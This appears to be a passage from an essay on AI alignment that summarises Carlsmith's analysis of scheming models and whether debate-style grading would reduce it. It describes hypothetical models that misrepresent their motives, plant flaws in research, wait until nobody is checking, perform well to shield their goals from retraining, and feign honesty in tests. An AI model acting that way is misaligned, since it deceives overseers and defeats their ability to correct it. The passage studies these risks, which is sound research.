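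Carlsmith expects careless human feedback to make models misrepresent themselves, and he borrows an example from Piper. If someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans, a reviewer would probably prefer a cheerful yes to a complicated answer, even if the complicated answer were truer. The model would learn to give the cheerful answer even if it had no interest in reward. A debate could correct this only if the critic could show that the cheerful answer was false, which is much harder for a claim about motives than for one about a story or a program.

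Accurate grades can also restrain a schemer without changing its goal. A schemer that plants a flaw in a research paper loses reward if the critic exposes the flaw. Carlsmith argues that a schemer will usually lose some reward by committing sabotage during training, and better grading would increase that loss. Training might then weaken the goal behind the sabotage, or it might teach the schemer to wait until nobody is checking.

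The gain is much smaller if gaming has other causes. A model might acquire a long-term goal by accident, perhaps because its developer trained it on long projects. If it understood its situation, it might decide that performing well would protect this goal from further training, or give it more power to pursue it later. It would have a reason to do every task properly, even if the grader were perfect.

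Training could also create such a goal directly. Suppose a capable model does mediocre work because it does not care much about the task. Its work would improve if it came to care about the task, or if it came to want reward as a means to something else. A perfect grader would reward both changes equally. Carlsmith doubts that training could turn a model into a schemer through small steps that each raise the reward, but he does not rule it out.

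He is concerned mainly because very many long-term goals could lead a model to seek reward, whereas far fewer other goals produce good performance. He does not treat this as decisive, because training can select very strongly between goals. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other suitable goal, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities would overcome those odds. But this works only if training favours the other goals, and accurate grades do not favour an honest model over a schemer when both do equally good work.

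Pressure against scheming could come from the extra reasoning it requires. In Carlsmith's illustration, a model can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input, and it spends ten of them, or 0.1 percent, working out that it should seek reward instead of using them on the task. Developers could make this extra reasoning hurt performance more by putting models under time pressure, but a small loss may not matter if training tolerates slightly imperfect performance.

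Carlsmith estimates about a 25 percent chance of scheming in a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has learned from ordinary human feedback on long, realistic tasks. He calls this a gut estimate and also gives reasons to doubt that a model would scheme, including that training might change a schemer's goals no matter how well it performed. The estimate does not separate gaming caused by graders' errors from gaming with other causes, so we cannot tell from it how much debate would reduce the risk.

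Models with these different motives can earn equal rewards, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart. Carlsmith suggests "honest tests", which offer a model a real reason to reveal what it wants. A developer could, for example, give a model control over its own score and truthfully tell it so. A model that wants reward for its own sake should take the opportunity. The developer could run this test on two policies, one trained with an unaided judge and one with a critic, to see whether more accurate grades had made reward-seeking less common. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a schemer might refuse in order to look honest.
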